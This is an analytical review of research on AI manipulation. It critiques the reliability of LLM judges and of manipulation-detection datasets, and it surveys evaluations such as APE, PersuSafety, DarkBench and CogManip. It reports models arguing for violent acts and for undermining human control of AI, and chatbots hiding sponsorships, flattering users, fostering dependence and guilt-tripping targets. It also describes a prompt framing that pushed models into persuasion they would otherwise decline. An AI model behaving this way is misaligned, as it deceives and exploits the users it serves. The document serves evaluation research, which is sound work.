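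Experts also labelled a small number of responses from the challenge set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge may have captured a more stable, though conservative, version of the cues than laypeople did. They say accuracy dropped because it is hard to automate judgements of cues that are partly open to interpretation and have no precise linguistic markers.

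However, an alpha of 0.15 means that the experts' agreement with the judge was barely better than chance. Their agreement with the laypeople was no better than chance. The researchers give neither the number of responses nor a margin of error, and in a small sample a gap of 0.2 could be luck. They also don't report how far the experts agreed with one another. If the experts' own alpha was 0.2, the judge did about as well as any judge could be expected to, but if it was 0.8, the judge did badly. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judge is stable, which would require giving it the same responses twice.

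The low agreement may partly reflect how the researchers chose the responses. An earlier judge had flagged all of them, so they resembled one another, and agreement coefficients tend to be low when items vary little. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But such a uniform sample is also poor evidence that the judge detects manipulation better than laypeople do.

### When few responses contain a cue

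We can also use the scores on clear examples to estimate how often the judge flags a response without the cue. Suppose there were 1,000 clear examples and *x* of them contained the cue. The judge correctly flagged 0.938*x* and missed 0.062*x*. A precision of 0.928 means it also wrongly flagged about 0.073*x*. These errors total 0.135*x*, and an accuracy of 0.948 means there were 52 of them, so *x* is about 386. The judge therefore wrongly flagged about 28 of the 614 examples without the cue, a false-positive rate of about 4.6%.

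If 2% of responses contained a cue, the judge would do as follows on 10,000 responses.

| | Cue present | No cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 188 | 448 | 636 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,352 | 9,364 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 30% of the flags would be right, compared with 93% on the clear examples. More than a third of the clear examples contained a cue.

This calculation assumes that the published scores pool all eight cues and that the same error rates apply to whole responses in ordinary use. The second assumption looks too pessimistic for some kinds of text. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated control conversations, in which the model had to help someone reach a decision without pushing either option, and the judge flagged only 1.9% of those responses. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate was 1.9%. At that rate, and with cues in 2% of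 responses, about half of the flags would be right.

A response counts as flagged if the judge finds any of the eight cues, so the difference in false-positive rates is larger for whole responses than for single cues. If the judge had a 4.6% false-positive rate for each cue, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 31% of clean responses. The judge is probably less likely to wrongly flag neutral help than an honest argument for one side. A company monitoring everyday questions might therefore see a rate near the lower one, and a company screening advertisements might see a rate closer to the higher one.

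Doubt in one's environment was relatively common among the few flags in the control conversations. We would expect this if the judge sometimes penalised an assistant for honestly questioning a weak source, though some of the flags may have been correct.

### Factual questions and interpretive ones

Other researchers have found much better agreement between LLM judges and experts. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, in which another model played a teenager or an adult who wants help. For each conversation, an LLM judge decided whether the tested model had shown a particular behaviour, good or bad. When experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases (kappa = 0.667).

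This does not mean that ImpactBench has a better judge, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. A kappa of 0.667 with 83.3% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 50%, so the two labels must have been almost equally common in the sample. If the judge and the experts had each found the behaviour in only a tenth of the cases, 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.07. Google DeepMind's challenge set, by contrast, consisted of responses that a judge had already found suspicious.

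Comparing the judge with a majority of the experts probably also helped, because it hides disagreement among them. A vote of two to one counts the same as three to nil. The range of the benchmark's 809 criteria, which extend far beyond manipulation, probably helped too. For example, one good behaviour is guiding a student's reasoning towards a solution, and the corresponding bad one is doing the task without teaching. A reader can often judge this from what the model did, without deciding whether it was fair.

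The question asked made a large difference in a study of sponsored recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the system prompt of a travel site's chatbot names certain airlines as sponsors. The user asks to book a cheaper flight with an airline that is not a sponsor. Three models then judged the same 1,000 replies on four points: whether the reply mentioned the sponsored flight, described that flight more favourably, concealed the price, and concealed the sponsorship.

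| Question | Kappa between pairs of judges | Yes from gpt-oss-120b | Yes from GPT-4o-mini | Yes from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the sponsored flight | 0.78 to 0.84 | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Describes it more favourably | 0.53 to 0.64 | 33% | 45% | 23% |
| Conceals the price | 0.19 to 0.46 | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| Conceals the sponsorship | 0.14 to 0.56 | 5% | 34% | 33% |

The judges mostly agreed on whether a reply mentioned a flight, which is a matter of fact, but agreed much less on whether it concealed the sponsorship, which depends on how clear a disclosure has to be. Concealment matters more for telling manipulation from advice. Depending on the judge, these ten models hid the sponsorship in a twentieth or a third of all replies.

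These results all measure agreement between models, and three models could agree on a label that most people would reject. The models used as judges are also well behind current models. But Maier and colleagues cite a survey that found a similar pattern when an older model, Llama 3 70B, was compared with human raters. Agreement was about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones.

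### Mistakes and different standards

Some disagreement is plainly due to error. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the judge read the chatbot's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge concluded that the chatbot had disclosed the sponsorship, although the user had seen no disclosure. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study, and it rose once the researchers removed the reasoning.

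Simple rules can mislabel text too. In another experiment, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and the researchers counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion. This rule would also count a reply that warned the user against the lender. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that fewer than 2% had such errors, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. If one reply in ten were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in 25.

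Other disagreement follows a pattern. In CEO Works' *From the Field*, a company that had human coaches grade an AI coach reports that its graders fell into two groups, strict graders who passed only excellent behaviour and lenient graders who failed only the worst. Agreement within the strict group was double the overall level. Grouping people by how they grade automatically raises agreement within each group, which explains some of the increase. Even so, the company stopped pressing its graders to agree and rewrote the rubric, splitting up criteria that covered several things and stating the standard for passing each one.

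The figures on concealed sponsorship show both kinds of disagreement. The open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b, flagged about 50 of the 1,000 replies, and GPT-4o-mini flagged about 340. Their kappa of 0.16 implies that GPT-4o-mini flagged roughly 45 of the same 50. The two judges seem to have ranked the replies similarly but used very different thresholds. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had a much higher kappa, 0.56, and flagged almost the same number of replies, but they gave different labels to about 200 of them, roughly 100 in each direction. A clearer rubric might help the first pair agree, but it is harder to say what would help the second, because neither judge is stricter than the other.

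Deciding when a message becomes manipulative can be a question of values. If a companion chatbot tells a user that it missed her and hopes to hear from her tomorrow, a therapist who works with isolated people might call this warmth, while one who treats compulsive internet use might call it a tactic to keep her coming back. Neither would have misread the message. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave open when an attempt to keep someone engaged becomes manipulative. They also cite research which argues that experts disagree about AI safety partly because their professional experience differs, and that testers should preserve such disagreement instead of averaging it away. However, their own headline figure measures agreement with a majority of experts, which doesn't preserve the disagreement.

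Researchers can separate these causes to some extent. If a reader labels the same message differently a month later, at least part of the disagreement is noise. If two readers agree once they learn that the discount was real, they disagreed because they were missing a fact. Differences that remain after both checks, and that correlate with people's professions or general strictness, are more likely to reflect standards or values. Google DeepMind's published figures do not show which of these causes made its experts and laypeople disagree.

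A company can still choose one standard for its own purposes, but it has to write the standard down. In a review of 445 benchmarks cited by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 21.7% had no definition of what they were supposed to measure. Where no standard applies, testers can use the split among readers as the label, so that a judge is not penalised for agreeing with four informed readers out of ten.

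## Recognising manipulation in conversations

Tests of manipulation recognition require a model to detect whether a conversation contains manipulation. More demanding tests also require it to identify the manipulator's tactic and the weakness it exploits in the victim. An app could use such a model to warn someone about a partner's messages, and a consumer agency could use one to check a shop chatbot's messages to customers. The difficulty of the task depends largely on the conversations without manipulation, which researchers call negative examples, because a misleading sales pitch can be much harder to distinguish from an honest one than a threat is from small talk.

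### Film dialogues

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first datasets for this task, draws on more than 220,000 exchanges between film characters. Few of these contain manipulation, so the researchers searched for likely cases. They looked for 175 phrases that websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive" and "know your place", and found 1,406 dialogues. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out likely manipulation, and it found another 3,739. Seventeen students then labelled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each, and 4,000 remained after a quality check.

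The students first decided whether a dialogue was manipulative. If it was, they could name up to three of eleven tactics and up to two of five weaknesses in the victim, such as naivety or low self-esteem. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.596 on the first question. Some students reported that long sessions had made them too quick to see manipulation.

The table shows how two models did on 583 test dialogues. All three annotators agreed on each dialogue, so the most disputed cases are missing.

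| Model | Manipulative dialogues flagged (of 399) | Other dialogues flagged (of 184) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 272 | 73 | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 316 | 78 | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, no examples | 398 | 176 | 70% | 52% |
| Flagging everything | 399 | 184 | 68% | 50% |

When neither model was shown examples, Llama 2 had a higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo, even though it flagged all but nine of the film dialogues as manipulative. Measured by balanced accuracy, Llama 2 could barely tell manipulative dialogues from the others. Training it on other datasets of abusive language hardly helped, but training it on the film dialogues raised its accuracy to 77%.

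GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B often mistook swearing and insults for manipulation. Of all 899 dialogues that the annotators agreed were not manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 and Llama 2 13B flagged 879. Naming the tactic was even harder. GPT-4 Turbo found most of the dialogues in which a character plays the victim, but it named that tactic so often that it was right only about one time in 18.

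The researchers' choice of dialogues also made GPT-4 Turbo look more precise than it would be on ordinary film dialogue. In the test set, 79% of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. The researchers had run the same model on the whole film corpus while building the dataset, and of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they checked, only 464 (34%) were manipulative.

One of the eleven tactics, "persuasion or seduction", covers the use of charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to make others lower their defences. Annotators chose a tactic only after deciding that a dialogue was manipulative, so the definition did not require them to label honest arguments manipulative. But a model given this definition could understandably flag a character who talks a friend out of a bad loan, because the definition includes logical reasoning.

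### Newer datasets

Film characters speak in a stylised way, so later researchers looked for more natural speech. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants vote one another out. They had Llama 3.1 70B pick out extracts in which someone used a particular tactic and others that contained no manipulation. Five students then labelled the extracts, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429.

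GPT-4o had to name the manipulation tactics in each extract or say that there were none. Its accuracy was 27% with a plain prompt and 42% with a two-step prompt that had it first list what each person said and did, then infer their attitudes. The dataset has 105 extracts without manipulation, so if accuracy means the share of extracts labelled exactly right, a model could have scored about 48%, higher than both results, by always answering "no manipulation".

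In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write conversations between a chatbot and a user about purchases, personal decisions, referendums and controversial claims. Some prompts told the chatbot to use one of seven manipulative tactics, some to be persuasive, and some to be helpful. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to use a tactic, 75% where it was told to be persuasive, and 10% where it was told to be helpful.

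Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the detectors that Contro and colleagues tested. It caught 96% of the conversations that annotators had called manipulative, and 87% of its flags were right. But judging by the annotators' verdicts for each type of prompt, about two thirds of all the conversations were manipulative, which would mean the model also flagged roughly three in ten of the rest. It was less reliable at identifying particular tactics. For example, it found 91% of the conversations in which the chatbot played on the user's fears, but more than half of its flags for that tactic were wrong. The researchers concluded that no detector they tested was ready for real monitoring, because false alarms would probably far outnumber correct flags.

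A fourth dataset, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of harmful replies. It contains 401 prompts, each with a harmful reply and a safe alternative. Six models scored between 71.8 and 89.7 out of 100 on a weighted measure of detection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest. A simpler classifier, trained on other safety data, scored 65.2.

All six models did worst on replies that undermine the user's autonomy through deception or coercive persuasion, averaging 71.4%. They did best on unsafe instructions that could cause injury, averaging 84.3%. We would expect this if the models rely on wording, because deception is harder to spot from wording than physical danger is. But the autonomy category has only 56 examples, and all six models judged the same ones, so a few unusual examples could have lowered every score.

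### Easy negative examples

We need to know what a test's negative examples are before we can interpret a manipulation detector's score. A detector that flags every attempt to persuade, honest or not, would score 100% if the negative examples were all small talk, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% if they were all honest persuasion.

| Dataset | Negative examples | Legitimate persuasion among them? |
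|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogues that looked manipulative to the search methods but not to annotators | Possibly, but nobody labelled it |
| Khanna and colleagues | *Survivor* extracts that a model had picked for containing no manipulation | Only by accident |
| Contro and colleagues | Mostly helpful conversations, and some persuasive ones | Yes, but little |
| Asif and colleagues | None, since the models classified only the harmful replies | No |

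Many of the non-manipulative film dialogues are hard to classify because they are angry or rude, and a model has to distinguish shouting from manipulation. This skill is useful, but it helps little in judging whether a friendly chatbot that recommends a supplement is being manipulative.

A language model chose the negative examples among the *Survivor* extracts because they seemed free of manipulation, so innocent conversations that look suspicious were unlikely to be included. In one extract that the annotators found easy, the contestants discuss how alliances form and whom they trust. In the test that Asif and colleagues ran, a model that called every reply unsafe would have got every safe-or-unsafe verdict right. This would be simple to fix, since their dataset already has a safe reply to every prompt.

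Contro and colleagues included conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade someone, but annotators labelled these manipulative in three quarters of their 144 judgements. That left about 36 judgements in which the annotator did not consider the persuasion manipulative. The detection scores combine these with the helpful conversations, so they do not show how often Gemini wrongly flagged honest persuasion.

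Three of the same researchers came closer to testing legitimate advice in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025). They generated 630 conversations. In a third of them the user asks for a product recommendation, in another third the chatbot brings up a product unprompted, and in the rest it recommends nothing. GPT-4 sorted 65% of the conversations correctly without examples and 86% after seeing one example of each kind. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, got 77% right without examples.

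Many of these negative examples are real recommendations, and some use the same sales tactics as the unrequested ones, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting a product. But the label depends only on who raised the subject, so a dishonest recommendation is still a negative example if the user asked for it. Unrequested advice can also be welcome, as when a chatbot tells someone planning a winter hike that she will need crampons.

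*HRGuard* (2026) makes some progress on negative examples. It contains 1,000 five-turn conversations about manipulation in relationships. Some users want help manipulating another person, for instance by planning a sequence of messages, while others describe repeated pressure and want help documenting it or protecting themselves. A model that reacts only to the subject will treat both kinds of user alike. Half of the conversations are reworded versions of the other half, which tests whether rewording changes the model's verdict. However, a victim asking for help is not trying to persuade anyone, so these examples do not test whether a model recognises legitimate persuasion.

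*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, a research plan from May 2025, stated that no dataset labelled both rational persuasion and manipulation. It proposed collecting about 1,000 comments of each kind from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's views. That would be a much better test, because the non-manipulative comments would also be attempts to persuade. *IMPACTeen* (2026) covers both persuasion and manipulation in a dataset of teenagers' communication.

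Other recent work uses models to label persuasion of every kind. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as annotators of persuasive techniques for an audit of 6,000 conversations. Gemini did best when measured against a sample labelled by two experts. Even after the experts discussed their disagreements, their kappa was 0.597 when every technique counted equally, compared with 0.847 when all the labels were pooled, probably because they agreed less on the rarer techniques. These labels don't show whether an appeal to emotion is fair. *CogManip* (2026) also uses an AI judge, but to score 13 models on their own manipulation.

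All the detection scores in this section come from models released by 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. Even a perfect score on the four datasets in the table would be weak evidence that a model can recognise legitimate advice, because few of the negative examples contain any.

### Hidden incentives and changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether conversations changed people's minds, which annotators' labels do not show. For its dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked a chatbot built on GPT-4o for everyday advice. Participants picked a question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data, and discussed it with the chatbot for five to ten turns.

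The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was harmful in two of these, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or selling her something, and prosocial in the other two. The last two conditions had no hidden incentive. In one condition of each pair, the chatbot received a profile of the user, with details such as her work, personality and values, and in the other it gave generic advice.

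Even when its hidden incentive was prosocial, the chatbot concealed its aim and had manipulative tactics available, so the conversation was not legitimate advice. The experiment can therefore separate harmful aims from good ones, but only the two conditions without a hidden incentive might count as honest advice.

Before and after the conversation, each participant rated a statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who had asked about loneliness, for example, rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Many people hardly moved, and rises and falls partly cancelled out, so the average rating rose by only 3.3 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that the incentive favoured. In a repeat with 115 people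 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot, the average movement was 15.8 points.

To check that the chatbot had followed its instructions, two people read a small sample of conversations and rated how strongly it pursued a hidden incentive. Their ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 in the conditions with an incentive and 1.4 in those without. An LLM judge with equivalent instructions also rated the incentive conditions higher, but its average for them was much lower than the human one, at 2.2 compared with 1.2 for the conditions without an incentive.

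Shen and colleagues then applied prompts from four earlier studies to the conversations and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. The correlation was −0.02 for the yes-or-no question that Wang and colleagues had used on film dialogues, 0.01 for a prompt for detecting lies, and 0.04 for one designed for manipulation in courtrooms. Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a reliable correlation, and it was weak, at 0.14.

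These results do not show that the detectors missed the manipulation, because even perfect labels would not correlate with the size of belief change if honest conversations changed people's minds as much as manipulative ones did. The measure also counts a shift away from a pushy chatbot's position the same as a shift towards it. In addition, the same appeal to guilt might move one person by 30 points and another not at all. The researchers say that detecting a tactic and predicting its effect are different tasks.

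They next gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked each model to predict the second rating.

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average predicted change (actual: 3.3) | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 15.6 |

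GPT-4o underestimated how far beliefs would rise, while Llama and Gemini overestimated it. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on average, but not for individuals. A monitoring system built on one of these models would need a correction specific to that model.

The correlations are well above zero, but the errors are large. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average, and only GPT-4o clearly did better. All four models did better on a second measure, which gives more weight to large errors. Part of the correlation may come from the models using the first rating rather than anything in the conversation, since a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95.

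Adding the participant's profile made little difference, except that DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the chatbot combined a harmful incentive with personalisation. All four models did worst when the chatbot combined personalisation with a prosocial incentive, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious steering has more predictable effects. If so, these predictions would be least reliable for subtle influence, which people are also least likely to notice.

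### Two replies to a lonely user

Suppose a woman who moved to a new city three months ago tells a chatbot that she feels lonely and has nobody to talk to. It might reply:

"I'm so glad you told me. New people can be exhausting, especially when you're as introverted as you are. You never have to explain yourself here. Come and talk to me every evening, and we'll get through this together."

Or it might reply:

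"I'm so glad you told me. Three months in a new place is hard, and I'm happy to talk tonight. You said you used to sing in a choir. Would you like to look for one nearby, or would it be easier to ring an old friend first?"

The first reply encourages her to depend on the chatbot, and the second helps her find company elsewhere. Both are warm and use what she has said about herself, and neither makes a clearly false claim. A detector that checks for threats, guilt or false urgency would find none in either. It might flag the remark about new people, which discourages her from meeting anyone, but a sympathetic friend could say the same thing.

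The system prompt would help reveal the chatbot's aim. If the company had told the chatbot to increase daily use, the invitation to talk every evening would serve an aim hidden from the user. But the second reply could also have a hidden aim. If a local choir paid for each new member, the chatbot might have written the same words without the user knowing why it suggested singing.

The detector would also need information about her life. If she is stuck at home for a month after an operation, talking to a chatbot every evening may be sensible. Suggesting that she ring an old friend would be poor advice if the friend is a controlling former partner. The second reply is safer in this respect because it asks what she would prefer and gives her a chance to correct it.

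It would be better to measure whether she still felt lonely some weeks later, and how many people she had seen, than to measure her beliefs. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, she would have rated whether AI can provide emotional support. Her rating could rise after either reply, so it would not distinguish them. After the second reply, she might have good reason to rate AI higher, since the chatbot had just helped her.

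The most useful evidence would probably come from later conversations, because a single reply can't show that someone has become dependent. Suppose a user says a week later that she has to go because she is meeting a colleague. A chatbot that supports her autonomy would wish her a good evening, while one that fosters dependence might try to keep her talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond to such goodbyes. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as pressing the user to answer or ignoring the goodbye. A sixth app used none. Two raters agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app. The tactics were narrowly defined, and a goodbye makes the judgement easier because the user has just said what she wants to do.

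## Whether models decline to persuade harmfully

A model that can recognise manipulation in other people's messages can still manipulate users itself, as when a companion app presses a user to stay after she has said goodbye. We also need to know what a model agrees to write, and what it writes when nobody has asked for persuasion.

A good model should help a man who wants to give up smoking and asks to be talked out of buying another packet, but it should refuse to help a recruiter for a terrorist group talk a lonely teenager into joining. Refusing or accepting every request for persuasion would get one of these cases wrong, so the model has to tell them apart.

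A model should consider the method of persuasion as well as the aim. Inventing a symptom to scare the smoker would be manipulative even though the aim is good. The consultant's argument for dumping waste has a bad aim, but it is made openly and manipulates nobody. A model might refuse because of either the aim or the method, and most tests vary only the aim.

### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure whether a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Testing extreme topics on real people would be unethical, and an argument that fails with one listener could still work on another. APE therefore uses a simulated listener:

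1. The system prompt gives the tested model a statement and tells it to persuade the user that the statement is right. It calls the exercise a research study and urges the model to argue as if its life depended on it.
2. GPT-4o plays the user. It starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a scale that runs to 100, so it disagrees with the statement from the outset.
3. The two models talk for three rounds.
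4. GPT-4o also acts as the evaluator, deciding whether each message from the tested model was an attempt to persuade. GPT-4o-mini checks separately for outright refusals.

Each message counts as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. The 600 statements fall into six equal categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and clearly harmful acts. The last category covers physical violence, mass murder, human trafficking, torture and the sexual abuse of minors.

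To check the evaluator, three researchers labelled messages from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out refusals because they are easy to spot. The evaluator's labels matched the majority's on 84% of the messages (kappa = 0.66). On clearly harmful topics they matched on 77%, even though the researchers agreed with one another most there, so ambiguous messages probably don't explain all of the evaluator's errors. Replacing the evaluator with each of four other models made little difference to the results. On the same conversations about clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65% across the five evaluators.

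Kowal and colleagues also tried to grade how forcefully a model was persuading. The evaluator did well at separating attempts from non-attempts, but with 100 levels of intensity it was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. APE therefore can't distinguish a mild attempt from a forceful one.

All the models in the 2025 comparison argued for every harmless fact and opinion. Most also argued for controversial claims, conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused some requests in all three of those categories, and Llama 3.1 8B refused some requests to argue for conspiracy theories. The models differed most on clearly harmful acts. The table adds results from a February 2026 follow-up by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*.

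| Model | Year of test | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30% |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | Very few |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | 2026 | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |

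GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control, while earlier models had refused almost none. Attempt rates rose and fell between versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate was higher than any of theirs. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google also found the model more prone to manipulate than earlier models.

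The two rows for Gemini 3 Pro show the same model at different settings for how much it reasons before answering. More reasoning eliminated most of its attempts to persuade, so it was evidently able to decline many of the requests it went along with at the low setting. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which made almost no attempts at either setting.

### Persuading others to do what the model won't help with

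To compare persuasion with direct help, Kowal and colleagues then had the user ask GPT-4o for help carrying out the act in each of the 100 clearly harmful topics. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, although it had tried to talk someone into the same acts in 59 cases. In their follow-up, the researchers report that leading models almost always refuse such direct requests.

One explanation is that safety training covered requests for help with a crime much more thoroughly than requests to promote one. A more lenient rule for arguments might be defensible on some topics, since an essay in favour of a robbery doesn't give anyone the means to carry it out. This reasoning doesn't apply to recruitment and incitement, where the persuasion itself is the harm.

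However, the two requests differed in more than what they asked for. The order to persuade came from the system prompt, while the request for help came from the user, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. The persuasion prompt also urged the model on and mentioned a study. When the researchers removed both from Gemini 3 Pro's prompt, it still tried to persuade on 75% of the clearly harmful topics, so they explain only a little of its behaviour. The researchers did not report a version in which the user asks for the persuasion, which would show how much the model's response depends on who gives the instruction.

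### Refusing the task and choosing the tactics

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model accepts a persuasion task and, if it does, which tactics it uses. Its framework, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with an unethical goal, such as a financial scam, and 100 with an ethically neutral one. OpenAI's o1 drafted the tasks, and people discarded those that seemed implausible. The persuader is given facts that its target isn't, such as the real quality of a product, and the conversation can last up to 15 turns. GPT-4o plays the target.

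People checked whether each of eight models refused the unethical tasks. To count as refusing, a model had to name the ethical problem, decline to take part, and keep declining for the rest of the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, and Mistral 7B accepted most. Model size did not reliably predict refusal, since the small Qwen2.5 7B refused more often than GPT-4o.

An LLM judge scored the tasks that models accepted for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Human checkers found 92.6% of these scores accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals do not predict how it will behave in the tasks it accepts.

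That conclusion fits the results, but the comparison between models is rough because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. If Claude refused the worst tasks, the rest should have been milder, which makes its score more surprising. But the judge was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was grading its own conversations. A capable model may also be more thorough in any role it accepts, honest or not.

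The neutral tasks are a better test of method, because a model has no reason to refuse the goal. In one experiment, the researchers told the persuader about its target's weak points, such as a strong need for approval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals then rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Llama 3.1 8B's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. A considerate adviser also speaks differently to an anxious person, and a judge could mistake some of that for exploitation, but it is hard to see a legitimate purpose for the extra guilt-tripping.

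The models did adapt their tactics to the goal in one respect, deceiving their targets far less in the neutral tasks than in the unethical ones. Pressure on the persuader, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, had a small effect, raising GPT-4o's average score across tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

### Manipulation that nobody requested

In APE and PersuSafety, someone instructs the model to persuade. When a user asks an ordinary question instead, any manipulation in the reply comes from the model or the company behind it. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) used APE's topics to test whether models persuade unprompted, and found no attempts in the clearly harmful category. Unrequested manipulation is more likely to involve flattery or a biased recommendation.

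Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for this milder kind with *DarkBench*. They adapted the idea of dark patterns, design features that steer users against their own intentions, and wrote 660 prompts to draw out six such patterns from 14 models released up to 2024. Three LLM judges labelled the replies.

| Pattern | Example of a prompt | Replies with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing the user's meaning) | Correct the grammar of a strong opinion | 79% |
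| User retention | Be my friend after a bad day | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Write an essay in favour of starvation diets | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Are you an empathetic person? | 35% |
| Brand bias | Which chatbot is best? | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Surely the Earth is flat? | 13% |

The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues chose prompts that invite the behaviour, so these figures don't show how often models manipulate people in ordinary use. In the harmful generation category, the user openly asks for the harmful text. Leaving that category out lowers the average only to about 47%.

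The two most common patterns, user retention and sneaking, are also the hardest to interpret. A judge marks user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, but the user in the example has said she has nobody to talk to and could use a friend. A supportive reply could therefore get the same mark as one that fostered dependence. Sneaking includes softening a claim such as "newspapers are irrelevant". Doing this without telling the user slightly changes what he wanted to say, but few people would call it manipulation.

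LLM judges and people agreed closely on harmful generation (kappa 0.90 to 0.98) but only moderately on sneaking (0.42 to 0.56). The choice of judge also affects the totals. In one set of annotations in the paper's appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate is 16%, about half its headline figure.

*CogManip* uses longer conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among emotional support, unclear rules, civic questions, shopping and life planning. Each of 13 models talked to a simulated user for four turns in every scenario, which produced 13,000 conversations. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

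Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than each of the other nine models. All four are highly capable, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more manipulation. The most common strategies were winning trust through flattery or excessive empathy, appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing others, and pretending to be neutral. Two blunter strategies, flatly denying the user's memories and refusing to admit a proven error, never appeared.

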